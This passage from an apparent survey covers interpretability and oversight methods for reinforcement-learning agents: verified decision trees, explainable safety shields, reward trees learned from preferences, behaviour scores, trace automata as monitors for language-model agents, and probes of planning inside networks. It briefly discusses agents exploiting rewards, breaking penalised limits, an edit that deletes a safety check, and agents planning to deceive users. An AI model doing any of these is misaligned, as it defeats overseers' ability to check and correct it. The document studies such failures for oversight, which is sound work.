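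### Choosing the property and the world model

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. One of Bastani and colleagues' trees kept the pole up for all 200 steps, as did the network it was distilled from, but neither was stable, meaning the pole did not settle upright. To get a stable tree, they had to distil a new one from a different controller. They proved in 3.9 seconds that this tree brings the pole to rest from any state close enough to upright.

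Kohler and colleagues call it an open problem to design queries that cover every risk. Their example for the lunar lander is whether the policy would push the lander downwards in any state close to the ground. A solver can answer this question, but only after an engineer has thought of it.

Even a well-chosen property can have a debatable limit. Farooq and Iqbal cite aviation guidance for their limit of 1%, under which a team of drones could have a collision in one mission in every hundred and still pass. An overseer responsible for drones above a crowd might want a much lower limit.

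The world model can also be wrong. If the heater raises the temperature by three degrees on a sunny day, the room can go from 20 to 23 degrees without any change to the tree or the calculation, and nothing in the proof would show this.

### Shields

A developer can also keep the network and use a shield to block its dangerous actions while it runs. At every step, the shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions, and the network chooses among them. The network can remain unreadable because the safety guarantee comes from the shield.

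Shields are hard to read too. A typical shield is a large table that lists the permitted actions for every state without explaining why they are permitted. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees to explain the shield instead of the network.

Their method starts from a world model with a finite number of states, a safety rule, and a number of steps h to look ahead, which can be infinite. The risk of a state s is the chance of breaking the rule within h steps if the agent acts as safely as possible:

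risk(s, h) = lowest probability, over all policies, of breaking the rule within h steps

The risk of an action a averages the risks of the states it can lead to:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1), summed over every next state s′

An action's risk is the chance of an accident if the agent takes that action now and acts as safely as possible from then on. A program computes these risks by working backwards from the states that already break the safety rule.

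The user then sets a threshold ε, the highest risk that an action may have. Together, the risks and the threshold sort every state into one of four categories:

| Category | Risk of the available actions | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | All at most ε | Every action |
| Critical | Some at most ε, some above | Only actions with a risk of at most ε |
| Dangerous | All above ε, though the agent has not yet broken the rule | Only the action with the lowest risk |
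| Unsafe | The agent has already broken the rule | Nothing |

With the threshold ε set to 0, the shield allows no avoidable risk. A higher threshold gives a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because it applies to each action separately. Each action's risk is calculated as if the agent will be careful afterwards, but the shield lets it take another risk at the next step. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent crosses a slippery frozen lake with ε = 0.075. In principle, twenty moves that each carry a 7.5% chance of falling into a hole give a 79% chance of falling in at some point.

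### Three levels of explanation

Rieder and colleagues use three kinds of tree to explain the shield. In their introductory example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The shield has forbidden the car to keep its speed, and a human operator asks why.

```
Car at 3, obstacle at 7: distance 4

Level 1   How risky is this state?
          Distance is between 3 and 10, so it is critical.

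Level 2   Which actions does the shield permit?
          Distance is below 5, so only braking.

Level 3   What would happen if the car kept its speed?
          Car at 5, obstacle at 7: distance 2.
          Even if it then brakes, the distance
          falls to 0 within two more steps.
```

The level 1 tree sorts all states into the four categories, and the program builds it before the agent starts work. Each critical or dangerous leaf of the level 1 tree has its own level 2 tree, which shows the actions the shield permits there. In the example, the car could also have kept its speed if the distance had been more than 5.

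Level 3 is an execution tree, whose branches are possible futures rather than tests. It begins with the forbidden action, followed by the safest action at every later step. If chance plays a part, an algorithm adds the most probable accidents one by one until their combined probability exceeds the threshold ε. For example, the tree for moving north from one point on the frozen lake contains accidents with a total probability of 8%, just above the 7.5% threshold.

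Unlike a policy tree, the execution tree shows where an action leads, though only for one forbidden action in one state.

### How small the trees are

Rieder and colleagues tested the method on a simulated highway, where a car must keep 20 metres away from other vehicles and ε is 0. The sizes below are the number of entries in the shield's table and the number of nodes in each tree:

| Highway | Shield as a table | Shield as one tree | Level 1 tree | Level 2 tree, average |
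|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, changing speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, changing speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

(The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for the last row: just under 70 nodes at level 1 and an average of 36 at level 2.)

Most of the reduction comes from using a tree at all. Rieder and colleagues made the single trees with dtControl, an existing program that turns a controller's table into a decision tree and lets experts guide the result. On the largest highway, this shrank the shield by a factor of about 400. Splitting the explanation into levels reduced what an operator has to look at by a further factor of about five, from 555 nodes to about 102.

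That saving applies to someone asking about one situation. The level 1 tree with 57 nodes has 29 leaves, and each critical or dangerous leaf has its own level 2 tree. If a dozen leaves have one, the whole set has about 600 nodes, more than the single tree, so an inspector who wants to check the entire shield gains little. The averages also include some large trees, such as a level 2 tree with 81 nodes for the two-lane highway with changing speed.

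### Explaining only what the agent may not do

An explanation of the shield avoids the main weakness of a surrogate tree. The level 1 tree puts every state of the world model in the right category, so it has no fidelity gap, and the shield enforces the limits that the trees describe. If the tree shows that the car may not accelerate in some situation, the car won't accelerate there, whatever its network has learned. Developers can also retrain the network without explaining the shield again. Mern and colleagues similarly restricted an agent to the branches of its surrogate tree, but their tree covers only the futures that follow from one starting state.

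The trees can be small because they leave out most of the agent's behaviour. They don't show which of the permitted actions the network will choose, or why. For example, a car that changes lanes every few seconds without getting too close to anyone would satisfy the shield, but the explanation given to its passengers would not include this habit. All three levels also leave out any harm that the safety rule doesn't cover.

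König and colleagues point out that shielding requires proving the shield safe instead of the policy, and that the shield must run for as long as the agent does. A tree policy that has passed verification needs no extra component.

The method requires a finite world model, which limits it to fairly simple tasks. Distances and speeds have to be whole numbers, and the table grows quickly with each new detail. On the three-lane highway, letting the car change its speed made the table 28 times larger.

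An incomplete model can make both the shield and its explanation wrong. During training on that highway, a few cars crashed despite the shield, which was supposed to allow no risk. Rieder and colleagues attribute the crashes to inaccuracies in the world model. They had already added the car's previous action to the state, because it affects the car's speed in the simulator. An operator who asked about the moments before a crash could have received a clear but wrong explanation of why the car was safe.

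The small trees also depend on tests that experts write by hand. One compares the car's braking distance with the distance to the vehicle in front. This is a sensible comparison, but the reader has to trust the calculation behind it. Another uses the distance to the next vehicle in the car's lane, which is set to 100 when there isn't one, so a large value can mean either a distant vehicle or an empty lane. Rieder and colleagues say that one more hand-written test would have made the largest level 1 tree much smaller, but writing it would have required more detailed knowledge of driving. They hope to generate such tests automatically.

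Nobody has tested these explanations on people. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes and leave a user study to future work. Such a study should also test the category names, because "safe" means only that no available action has a risk above ε. On the frozen lake, an agent in a "safe" state can still make a move with a 7.5% chance of ending in a hole.

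## Explaining aims, expected outcomes and patterns of behaviour

A policy tree gives only the action for each state, not the outcome that usually follows or the reward used to train the agent. A shield's execution tree, by contrast, shows an operator where a forbidden action would lead.

This gap is easy to see on the simulated road in *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2021). The road is 3 units long with a wall at each end, and at every step a vehicle raises or lowers its speed by 0.001. Bewley and Lawry computed the best policy for several reward functions. In one, the vehicle gains 10 points for hitting either wall and loses a little for speed. In another, it loses 100 points for hitting a wall and gains a little for speed.

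When both agents are in the middle of the road, moving right at 0.03 units per step, the best action for both is to accelerate to the right. The first agent keeps accelerating and hits the wall about 32 steps later. The second has to start braking after about half a unit to stop short of the wall.

An overseer who follows the path for that state reaches the same action in either agent's tree. The full trees differ near the walls, so someone who reads every leaf could tell the agents apart. But even a full tree may not be enough to identify an agent's reward, because the same tree can be optimal for several rewards, as on the four-cell grid.

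### A tree for actions, value and movement

Bewley and Lawry put more information into each leaf. Their method, TripleTree, starts from a chronological record of states, actions and rewards. For every step, it computes the value, which is the discounted reward the agent went on to collect, and the change in state from that step to the next. Each leaf then holds a predicted action, an average value and an average change in state. It also holds the probability of moving to each other leaf next, and how long that usually takes.

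Where CART considers only the actions, TripleTree chooses the split with the highest

score = θ₁ ΔA/A₀ + θ₂ ΔV/V₀ + θ₃ ΔD/D₀

Here ΔA is how much the split reduces the variety of actions, and A₀ is the variety at the root, before any split. The other two terms are the equivalent ratios for the variance of the value and of the changes in state. Dividing by the root's figures puts all three terms on the same scale, and the weights θ set how much each counts. With weights of 1, 0 and 0, the result is an ordinary policy tree.

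Suppose one split only removes 30% of the variety in actions, while another removes 60% of the variance in value without separating any actions. A policy tree would use the first, but TripleTree, with weights of one third each, scores them 0.1 and 0.2 and uses the second. Splitting on value is useful when an agent takes the same action in situations with very different prospects. In one of the road policies, the vehicle accelerates towards the right-hand wall even when it can no longer avoid a crash, because speed earns reward until the crash.

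A program turns the leaf boundaries into short explanations. In one state, the agent accelerates to the right because its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045. It would have done the opposite at a speed of 0.045 or more. In another state, the expected value would drop to 0.3 or less if the position were at least 2.64 and the speed at least 0.024, that is, if the agent were close to the right-hand wall and moving towards it. A policy tree could supply the two facts about the agent's action, but not the one about expected value.

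A tree needs more leaves to include the extra information and still predict actions as well. In the road environment, trees with equal weights predicted actions about as well as trees fitted to actions alone once they had enough leaves, but they were furthest behind at around 50 to 100 leaves.

TripleTree also found a fault in the best-performing lunar lander agent in a public collection. The landing task is symmetrical, but the agent collected more reward when it approached from the left. From the right it took a wider route and sometimes missed the landing zone, then had to shuffle along the ground to reach it. Bewley and Lawry found this by plotting the values and movements of the tree's 450 leaves on a map, which is easier than reading that many leaves.

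The values in the leaves are averages of rewards that an observer recorded, not values from inside the agent. If an agent has learned to pursue something that merely correlates with the reward, its tree shows the same values as the tree of an agent that pursues the reward itself. TripleTree also assumes that every feature already has a clear meaning, which is why Bewley and colleagues had previously worked on selecting features.

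### What an action makes possible

People often explain an action by a later one that it allows. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that 30 people wrote 240 explanations of agents playing StarCraft II, and that references to future actions were among the most common elements. The paper calls the later action "distal" and generates explanations that include it:

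1. Fit a surrogate tree with only as many leaves as the agent has actions, and take the tests on the path to the current action.
2. Keep the tests whose features lie on a causal chain from that action to a reward. The chains come from a graph of the game that the researchers drew by hand.
3. Predict the later action with a recurrent neural network, a type of network that processes sequences.
4. Put the results into a sentence template.

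Someone might ask why the agent is training a marine instead of building a barracks. It is doing so because it has fewer than 18 units, training a marine enables it to attack, and its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

Ninety people took part in the main experiment. Each saw three scenarios: one without explanations, one with causal explanations from an earlier method, and one with distal explanations, in varying combinations. They then answered four questions per scenario. In the first two scenarios they predicted the agent's next action, and in the third they worked with the agent and chose their own next action.

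| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy an enemy base | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build something together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations beat no explanation in all three scenarios. They clearly beat causal explanations only in the third, since the differences in the other two could be due to chance. The paper leaves the reason for further research. Perhaps a partner who knows what the agent is preparing to do can work out how to help, whereas someone predicting the agent's next action has less use for that knowledge.

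The hand-drawn causal graph is the weak point for an overseer. The "goal" in each explanation is whatever the researchers placed at the end of the causal chain, so if training had given the agent a different aim, the explanation would still show the researchers' goal. The surrogate tree also makes errors. It predicted 97% of the StarCraft agent's actions, but only 73% of a lunar lander's and 68% of a walking robot's.

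### Changes during training

An overseer who approved an agent last month may want to know what has changed since then. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022), in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*, divide the state space into regions and the training history into periods, and then count how often the agent moves from one region to another in each period. They choose the divisions that bring out the differences between periods, by maximising

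JSD − α(m − 1) − β(n − 1)

where m is the number of regions, n is the number of periods, and α and β are charges for adding more of each. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a single move tells an observer about the period it came from. Suppose an agent leaves a junction by the left door 75% of the time in one period and 25% of the time in another of equal length. The JSD is then about 0.19 bits. It would be 1 bit if the agent had switched completely from left to right, and 0 if nothing had changed.

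The algorithm begins with one region and repeatedly adds the axis-parallel split that raises the score most, then divides the history into periods in the same way. For an agent learning to cross a maze, it reduced 750 episodes to 12 regions and 10 periods. A reader can compare the periods using one small diagram of moves for each.

Rare changes can disappear from such a summary. If emergencies account for 0.5% of an agent's moves in each of two periods, and retraining completely reverses what the agent does in them, the change can add at most 0.005 bits to the JSD. With α at 0.05, as in the maze example, the algorithm would never create a region to show it. An overseer could apply the method to the emergencies alone, but only if someone has already identified them.

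### Learning a readable reward from preferences

All of these methods describe an agent's behaviour after the fact. A reward tree instead makes the training objective readable. It looks like a policy tree, except that each leaf holds a reward value instead of an action. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) introduced a way to learn these trees from preferences and tested it on four standard tasks with both simulated and human feedback.

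Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refined the method for a simulated fast jet. Expert pilots know good flying when they see it but can't always explain what makes it good, so asking them to write down a reward may not work. Asking them to compare two flights is easier. The method works as follows:

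1. Show an evaluator two recorded flights and ask which is better. Repeat this for many pairs.
2. Give each flight i a score gᵢ, choosing the scores that best fit the answers under the rule below.
3. Divide each flight's score equally among its time steps.
4. Set the reward of each leaf to the average share of the time steps that fall into it.
5. Grow the tree by adding whichever split leaves the fewest answers wrongly predicted, then prune it.
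6. Train the agent on this reward, add its new flights to the collection, and return to step 1.

The rule in step 2 is

P(flight j beats flight i) = 1 / (1 + e^(gᵢ − gⱼ))

Flights with equal scores each win half the time, and a flight with a lead of 2 wins about 88% of the time.

Take two flights of 20 steps with scores of −20 and −60, so that each step counts −1 in the first flight and −3 in the second. The first spends 2 steps below an altitude of 50 and the second spends 6. If the tree splits at that altitude, the rewards are

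below 50: (2 × −1 + 6 × −3) / 8 = −2.5

50 or above: (18 × −1 + 14 × −3) / 32 ≈ −1.9

Flying low earns less reward, which is right if the evaluator chose based on altitude. But the method has no information about the reason for the choice, so the 14 steps the second flight spent higher up also reduce the reward for flying high. With many flights, such errors tend to average out.

In the aircraft experiments, a hidden formula, not a pilot, compared the flights and always ranked the one with the higher true reward first. For each tree, it supplied 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights described by 30 features. Bewley and colleagues repeated this with neural networks as the reward model and measured how much performance each model lost. In the table, 0% means performing as well as an agent that uses the true formula as its reward, and 100% means performing as badly as flying at random. The figures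 are medians of ten runs.

| Task | Neural reward | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Turn and follow another jet on a straight path | 0% | 12% |
| Chase a jet that turns erratically | −3% | 4% |
| Approach a runway | 1.4% | 5% |

(A negative loss means that the agent did slightly better than with the true formula, perhaps because the learned reward gave it more helpful guidance along the way.)

The trees had only about 20 leaves and reduced performance only slightly. They did worst on the first task, where the true reward is a weighted sum, which a tree can only approximate in steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as the true reward becomes less linear, but acknowledge that this needs more experiments. Performance also didn't drop much until about 20% of the simulated evaluator's answers were wrong, which is encouraging for use with real people.

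### What one reward tree revealed

Bewley and colleagues then examined the best tree for the chase task, which had 17 leaves. The true reward was

−( |distance − 20| + 10 × aiming error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50 )

where the aiming error is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the other jet. Over all the time steps in the training flights, the tree's reward had a correlation of 0.903 with the true one.

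Reading the tree shows details that the correlation doesn't. The tree tests all four right features and gives a low reward below an altitude of exactly 50. But the lowest distance it tests is 43.3, so it misses the ideal distance of 20. If nothing else differs, an agent earns as much at a distance of 5 as at 40. An engineer who knows about flying would notice that the distance tests don't discourage the agent from getting too close, and could ask the evaluator to compare more flights at short range. This gap would be much harder to find in a neural reward.

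A reader can also trace a leaf back to the comparisons behind it. The low-altitude leaf contains 30 time steps from four flights. The evaluator made 49 comparisons between a flight that entered this leaf and one that visited the neighbouring leaf instead, and it preferred the second flight every time. This is good evidence for the altitude limit, although it all depends on the same four low flights.

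Another leaf has almost no support. It gives a high reward at distances above 73, where the agent is much too far away, because of a single time step from one of the best flights. The flight was good for other reasons, but the equal division in step 3 gave that time step a share of the credit. Checking how many time steps each leaf contains would reveal the error.

### From a readable reward to safe behaviour

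The chase tree penalises low flying correctly, but the agent that used it still went below an altitude of 50 in 8 of 500 flights. Bewley and colleagues count this as a success because the agent had clearly learned the limit, but an overseer who treats the limit as absolute would count eight violations.

The way the agent chooses its actions may be part of the explanation. It samples possible plans for the next ten steps, uses neural networks to predict where each would take the aircraft, and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. These predictions can be wrong, and the agent can begin a dive that ends beyond the ten steps it considers. Unlike the reward, the networks that predict the aircraft's motion are not readable.

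Even a perfect planner may break a limit when the reward only penalises breaking it. Suppose the agent loses 5 points for each step it flies low, and a two-step dive puts the aircraft in a position that earns 1 extra point for each of the next 15 steps. The agent loses 10 points by diving and gains 15, so it dives. To work this out from the tree, a reader would have to add up the rewards along whole flights, which requires knowing how the aircraft moves.

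An agent can also earn a well-understood reward in an unexpected way. The reward in Pong is the score, yet agents learned to follow the opponent's paddle. On two of the three tasks in the aircraft study, the trees predicted the evaluator's preferences better than the neural networks did, but the agents that used the trees flew worse. A reward tree therefore helps an overseer check what the training encourages, but the overseer still has to examine the resulting policy.

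### Defining a pattern of behaviour

Some faults are visible only across many actions. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical music service that plays "The Final Countdown" in answer to 10% of all requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so only the pattern needs explaining. An explanation of the whole policy would be too broad, because most of what the service does is fine.

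They propose that users define a behaviour as a number calculated from the policy, with higher numbers for stronger behaviour. For tailgating, the number is the average of

1 − P(slow down)

over a fixed set of recorded situations in which the car is close behind another. If the policy slows down with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 in four such situations, its tailgating score is 0.5. An overseer could track this score during training, or ask which training experiences raised it. For a tree policy the calculation is especially simple, since a program only has to count the situations that lead to a leaf other than "slow down".

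Rachum and colleagues demonstrated such a score in a simulated highway. They picked six situations in which turning left, turning right or speeding up had led to a crash two steps later, and measured how likely the agent was to repeat those actions as training went on. The agent first learned to survive by driving slowly in the right-hand lane. After about four million steps it began to drive faster and crash more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalty for the extra crashes. The reward explains the behaviour here, while the score only measures how strong it is.

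These scores depend heavily on the choice of situations and actions. The tailgating score also rises when the car changes lanes instead of braking, which may be safe. An overtaking score based on situations 20 metres behind another car would miss an agent that waits until it is 10 metres away to overtake. Rachum and colleagues discuss how three existing methods could explain such scores, but have not implemented any of them. They call it an open question whether explanations of behaviour help people make better decisions.

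### How far one decision extends

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, start from a single decision and ask how much the situation would have to change before the agent did something else. Their method queries the agent's own policy, so it doesn't need a surrogate and has no fidelity gap. It changes one feature of the state by one step, checks the action, and continues outwards from every state in which the action stays the same. The result has two parts:

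- the robustness region, which contains all the connected states with the same action
- the minimal counterfactuals, which are the smallest changes that produce a different action.

They tested it using one network at three stages of training, on a game in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination.

| Decision | Untrained | Half trained | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi is at the passenger's location | Drives into a wall, 9 states | Picks up, 3 states | Picks up, 3 states |
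| Taxi must drive to the passenger | Not reported | Goes the wrong way, 1 state | Goes south, 125 states |

The region for picking up is small because the action is right only when the taxi and the passenger are in the same place. Its three states differ only in the destination, which shouldn't matter before pickup. The region for driving south is large because that move is right in many situations. A region's size is therefore informative only when compared with how large the region should be.

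The large region is also a reason not to infer an aim from a single move. The fully trained taxi goes south for many combinations of passenger and destination, so the move alone is poor evidence that it is heading for this particular passenger. On a second task, in which an agent crosses a small room, the method found a state where the region for moving forward contained only two states. Almost any small change made the agent turn instead, and its average reward had not revealed this fragility.

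The search is exact, but it needs discrete features, such as grid positions, and it takes longer as the region grows. For large problems, Elashkin and Grumberg stop at the nearest counterfactuals. The region can include states the agent could never reach. Elashkin and Grumberg did not test whether people draw better conclusions from the region.

### Bewley's list of unfinished work

*Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, Bewley's doctoral thesis from January 2024, brings together TripleTree, the summaries of training and the reward trees. It lists three tasks for future research: thorough user evaluations in real-world domains, tree-learning algorithms that scale better and find better trees, and an extension to several interacting agents.

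Researchers have made the most progress on learning trees, with SYMPOL and the exact searches by Demirović and colleagues and by Andriushchenko and colleagues. *SPLIT-PO*, a bachelor's thesis by Hellouin de Menibus (2025), presents another way to train sparse trees with gradients. All of these methods learn policy trees, but learning a reward tree is a different problem, because the evaluator judges whole flights and the algorithm has to work out which moments deserved the credit.

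Early work on several agents includes Farooq and Iqbal's decision trees for a team of drones. These trees contain only actions, so they don't show how the other drones respond to one drone's move, or what the team is trying to achieve.

User evaluation has advanced least. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, an earlier account of the aircraft experiments, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) announced a test with real human preferences, but the version published in 2023 still lists it as future work. The later user studies by Towers and colleagues and by Qian and colleagues both used Ms. Pac-Man, and neither asked pilots, doctors or other professionals to judge an agent they might have to supervise.

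## Agents too complex for a tree

Nearly all the agents described so far receive a fixed list of numbers, or a screen that a program can turn into one, and choose from a known set of moves. Language-model agents don't fit this pattern. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The agent's input is all the text so far, including its instructions, the documents it has opened and the results of earlier tool calls. Its output is more text, and the surrounding software carries out any tool calls it contains.

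### Text has no fixed list of features

CART builds a tree by trying every feature and threshold, so it needs a list of features. A developer could treat each position in the text as a feature and test, for example, whether the fortieth token is "delete". But adding one word at the start shifts every later token, so the test checks a different word. Testing whether a word occurs anywhere avoids this problem but ignores word order. "Ask Ann before you email Bob" and "ask Bob before you email Ann" contain the same words but call for different actions.

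Text is difficult for a tree mainly because a small change, such as adding the word "not", can reverse what the agent should do. The number of possible texts matters less. Cart-Pole has infinitely many states, but one leaf can cover a wide range of them because a small change in the pole's angle seldom changes the right push.

The leaves are also a problem because they represent actions, and an agent that writes emails has as many possible actions as there are possible emails. A developer could label a leaf "send an email", but an overseer usually needs to know the email's contents.

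A fixed list of features doesn't guarantee a readable tree either. The drones that Farooq and Iqbal studied have 50 features each, and their trees grow from about 1,800 internal nodes to about 4,200 when the depth rises from 15 to 20. The most often tested feature, the distance to the nearest target, accounts for only 18% of the tests, so a reader can't ignore the other features.

A developer can force a language model into the standard framework by restricting the task. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the policy as

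π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

Here the function I converts the state s into a prompt, f is the language model, and O extracts an action from the reply. On the four-cell grid, the prompt would contain the agent's coordinates and the rules, and O would search the reply for "left", "right", "up" or "down". Four queries would give the complete policy, and one could then fit a tree to it. The paper uses this set-up to check safety properties, with a program that explores only the states the policy can reach.

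This works only if the task has a manageable number of states, the same prompt always produces the same action, and the agent remembers nothing from earlier steps. Most language-model agents do remember, because their prompt includes their earlier steps, so they may never receive exactly the same input twice.

### Rules and state machines from language models

Researchers have still extracted trees and rules from language models for narrow tasks. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a language model writes two trees for an agent that works with unfamiliar partners. One predicts what the partner will do, and the other uses that prediction to choose the agent's action. The language model then translates both into code. *Program Distillation* (2026) turns a language model's reasoning into standalone programs for 27 control tasks.

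Both methods produce policies that control an agent directly, not surrogates for a language-model agent. A language model may write one rule but follow another when it controls the agent itself, so a readable tree it wrote is no evidence of how it would behave.

*Trace2Policy* (2026) derives rules from people's decisions instead of an agent's. A language model read experts' records of appeals, including disputes over packaging damage, and wrote 62 rules covering 41 situations. Rewritten in Python, the rules ran without calls to a language model and scored 79.6%, 77.3% and 76.8% on three benchmarks from real operations. These scores measure task performance, and the rules describe the experts, so the results don't show how closely such rules would match an agent's decisions.

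One condition in the rules is that the feedback "mentions intact outer packaging". This looks like a test in a tree, but a program has to decide which messages meet it, so a reader can follow the rule without knowing which messages those are. The same was true of the drone whose tree tested a number from a camera image.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) comes closer to a surrogate, because it summarises what language-model agents did. From records of their runs, it builds a finite-state machine, a diagram of steps joined by arrows. An arrow goes from one step to another if the second directly followed the first in some run. Suppose the records contain two runs:

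```
run 1:   search -> open -> edit -> test
run 2:   search -> open -> test -> edit -> test
```

The machine then has arrows from "search" to "open", from "open" to "edit" and "test", and between "edit" and "test" in both directions. A program can build it in milliseconds and use it to predict the next step, predict failures and stop a failing run early. The paper concludes that language-model agents "admit compact structural abstractions" that developers can use for safety auditing.

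This is reasonable for spotting unusual runs. If an agent goes straight from "search" to "test", the monitor can raise an alarm. But a missing arrow means only that nobody has recorded that sequence, and an arrow doesn't show under what conditions the agent takes it. An edit that repairs a bug and an edit that deletes a safety check also count as the same step. Fidelity here would be the share of next steps the machine predicts correctly in new runs, and it could be very high even if the machine left out the difference an overseer cares about.

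### Finding a plan inside a network

Researchers can study the calculations inside an agent's network instead of fitting a simpler model to its behaviour. Some of the clearest results come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and planning ahead helps.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that had learned Sokoban from rewards alone. Nobody had given it a world model or a planning algorithm. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. They looked for a plan as follows:

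1. Guess what a plan might contain. For each square, they chose the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either could also be "never".
2. Train a probe to predict these facts from the memory. The probe computes a weighted sum of a square's 32 numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum.
3. Draw the predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving.
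4. Change the plan by adding the probe's weights for a chosen answer to a square's numbers, and see whether the agent follows the new plan.

The last step tests fidelity. A network may hold information that it never uses, so an accurate probe doesn't prove that the agent acts on the plan. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the network's activations to represent "never" on the short route and a direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edit with random weights of similar size in place of the probe's.

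| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random changes alone often sent the agent the long way round, but the probes did far better, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan. The evidence is weaker for the boxes, especially in layer 1.

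Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another network with the same design and found that they could read much of the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory, each of which holds one number per square, and identified 59 that carry the plan. In one of these, a high value on a square means that a box there will later move right. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

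Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the network builds its plan. It extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. Based on this account, they made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong, and the network, which had trained on 10 by 10 boards, solved a 40 by 40 level.

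This approach gives an overseer a forecast of where the agent is heading many steps ahead, which a policy tree does not. It also leaves the network unchanged, so the agent loses no capability. However, it requires expert labour, and the account remains incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. When they changed channels to make the agent take a different action, they succeeded 86.3% of the time with the box channels but only 53.2% with the agent channels. They attribute the lower rate to the agent channels having no effect while the agent is pushing a box.

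Plans are also unusually easy to look for in a Sokoban agent, because each square of the board has its own place in the network's memory and researchers can guess in advance what a plan would look like. If a language-model agent were planning to deceive a user, researchers would have no board to map the plan onto.

### Networks with most weights set to zero

In an ordinary network almost every unit connects to many others, and one unit often takes part in several unrelated calculations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each part of the network. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

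They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" network that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string has to end, a later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type.

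Gao and colleagues ran two tests of whether such circuits are faithful. They froze each unit outside the circuit at its average value, and the network could still do the task. They then froze only the circuit, and performance fell sharply. So the circuit is sufficient and necessary for the task. They acknowledge that freezing units at their averages is an imperfect test.

A stronger test is whether people can use the circuit to predict a mistake that nobody has seen. One model has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Its circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and the model outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes a nested list with two brackets. In a nested list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.05,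 so the model should wrongly output only one. Gao and colleagues tried long lists and found this error in both the complete sparse model and dense models of similar ability.

That is more than a surrogate tree usually provides. A tree fitted to short lists could match the model perfectly on those lists without showing that length matters.

### What sparsity costs

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of equal capability. Gao and colleagues don't expect this method ever to produce a readable model at the frontier of capability. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year later, still describes this as a challenge.

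Limiting the number of non-zero weights lowers a language model's capability, just as limiting the number of leaves lowers a tree's return. Relaxing either limit restores performance but makes the model harder to read. However, Gao and colleagues found that widening a sparse network while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved both capability and interpretability. The nearest equivalent for a tree is a larger choice of features to test. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which limits how many units are active at once rather than how many weights are non-zero, also reports that a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity.

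Small circuits don't make the whole network readable either. Each circuit covers one narrow task, so it is closer to one path through a decision tree than to the whole tree. Interpreting one circuit took a researcher about a day, even though the team had picked tasks that looked simple.

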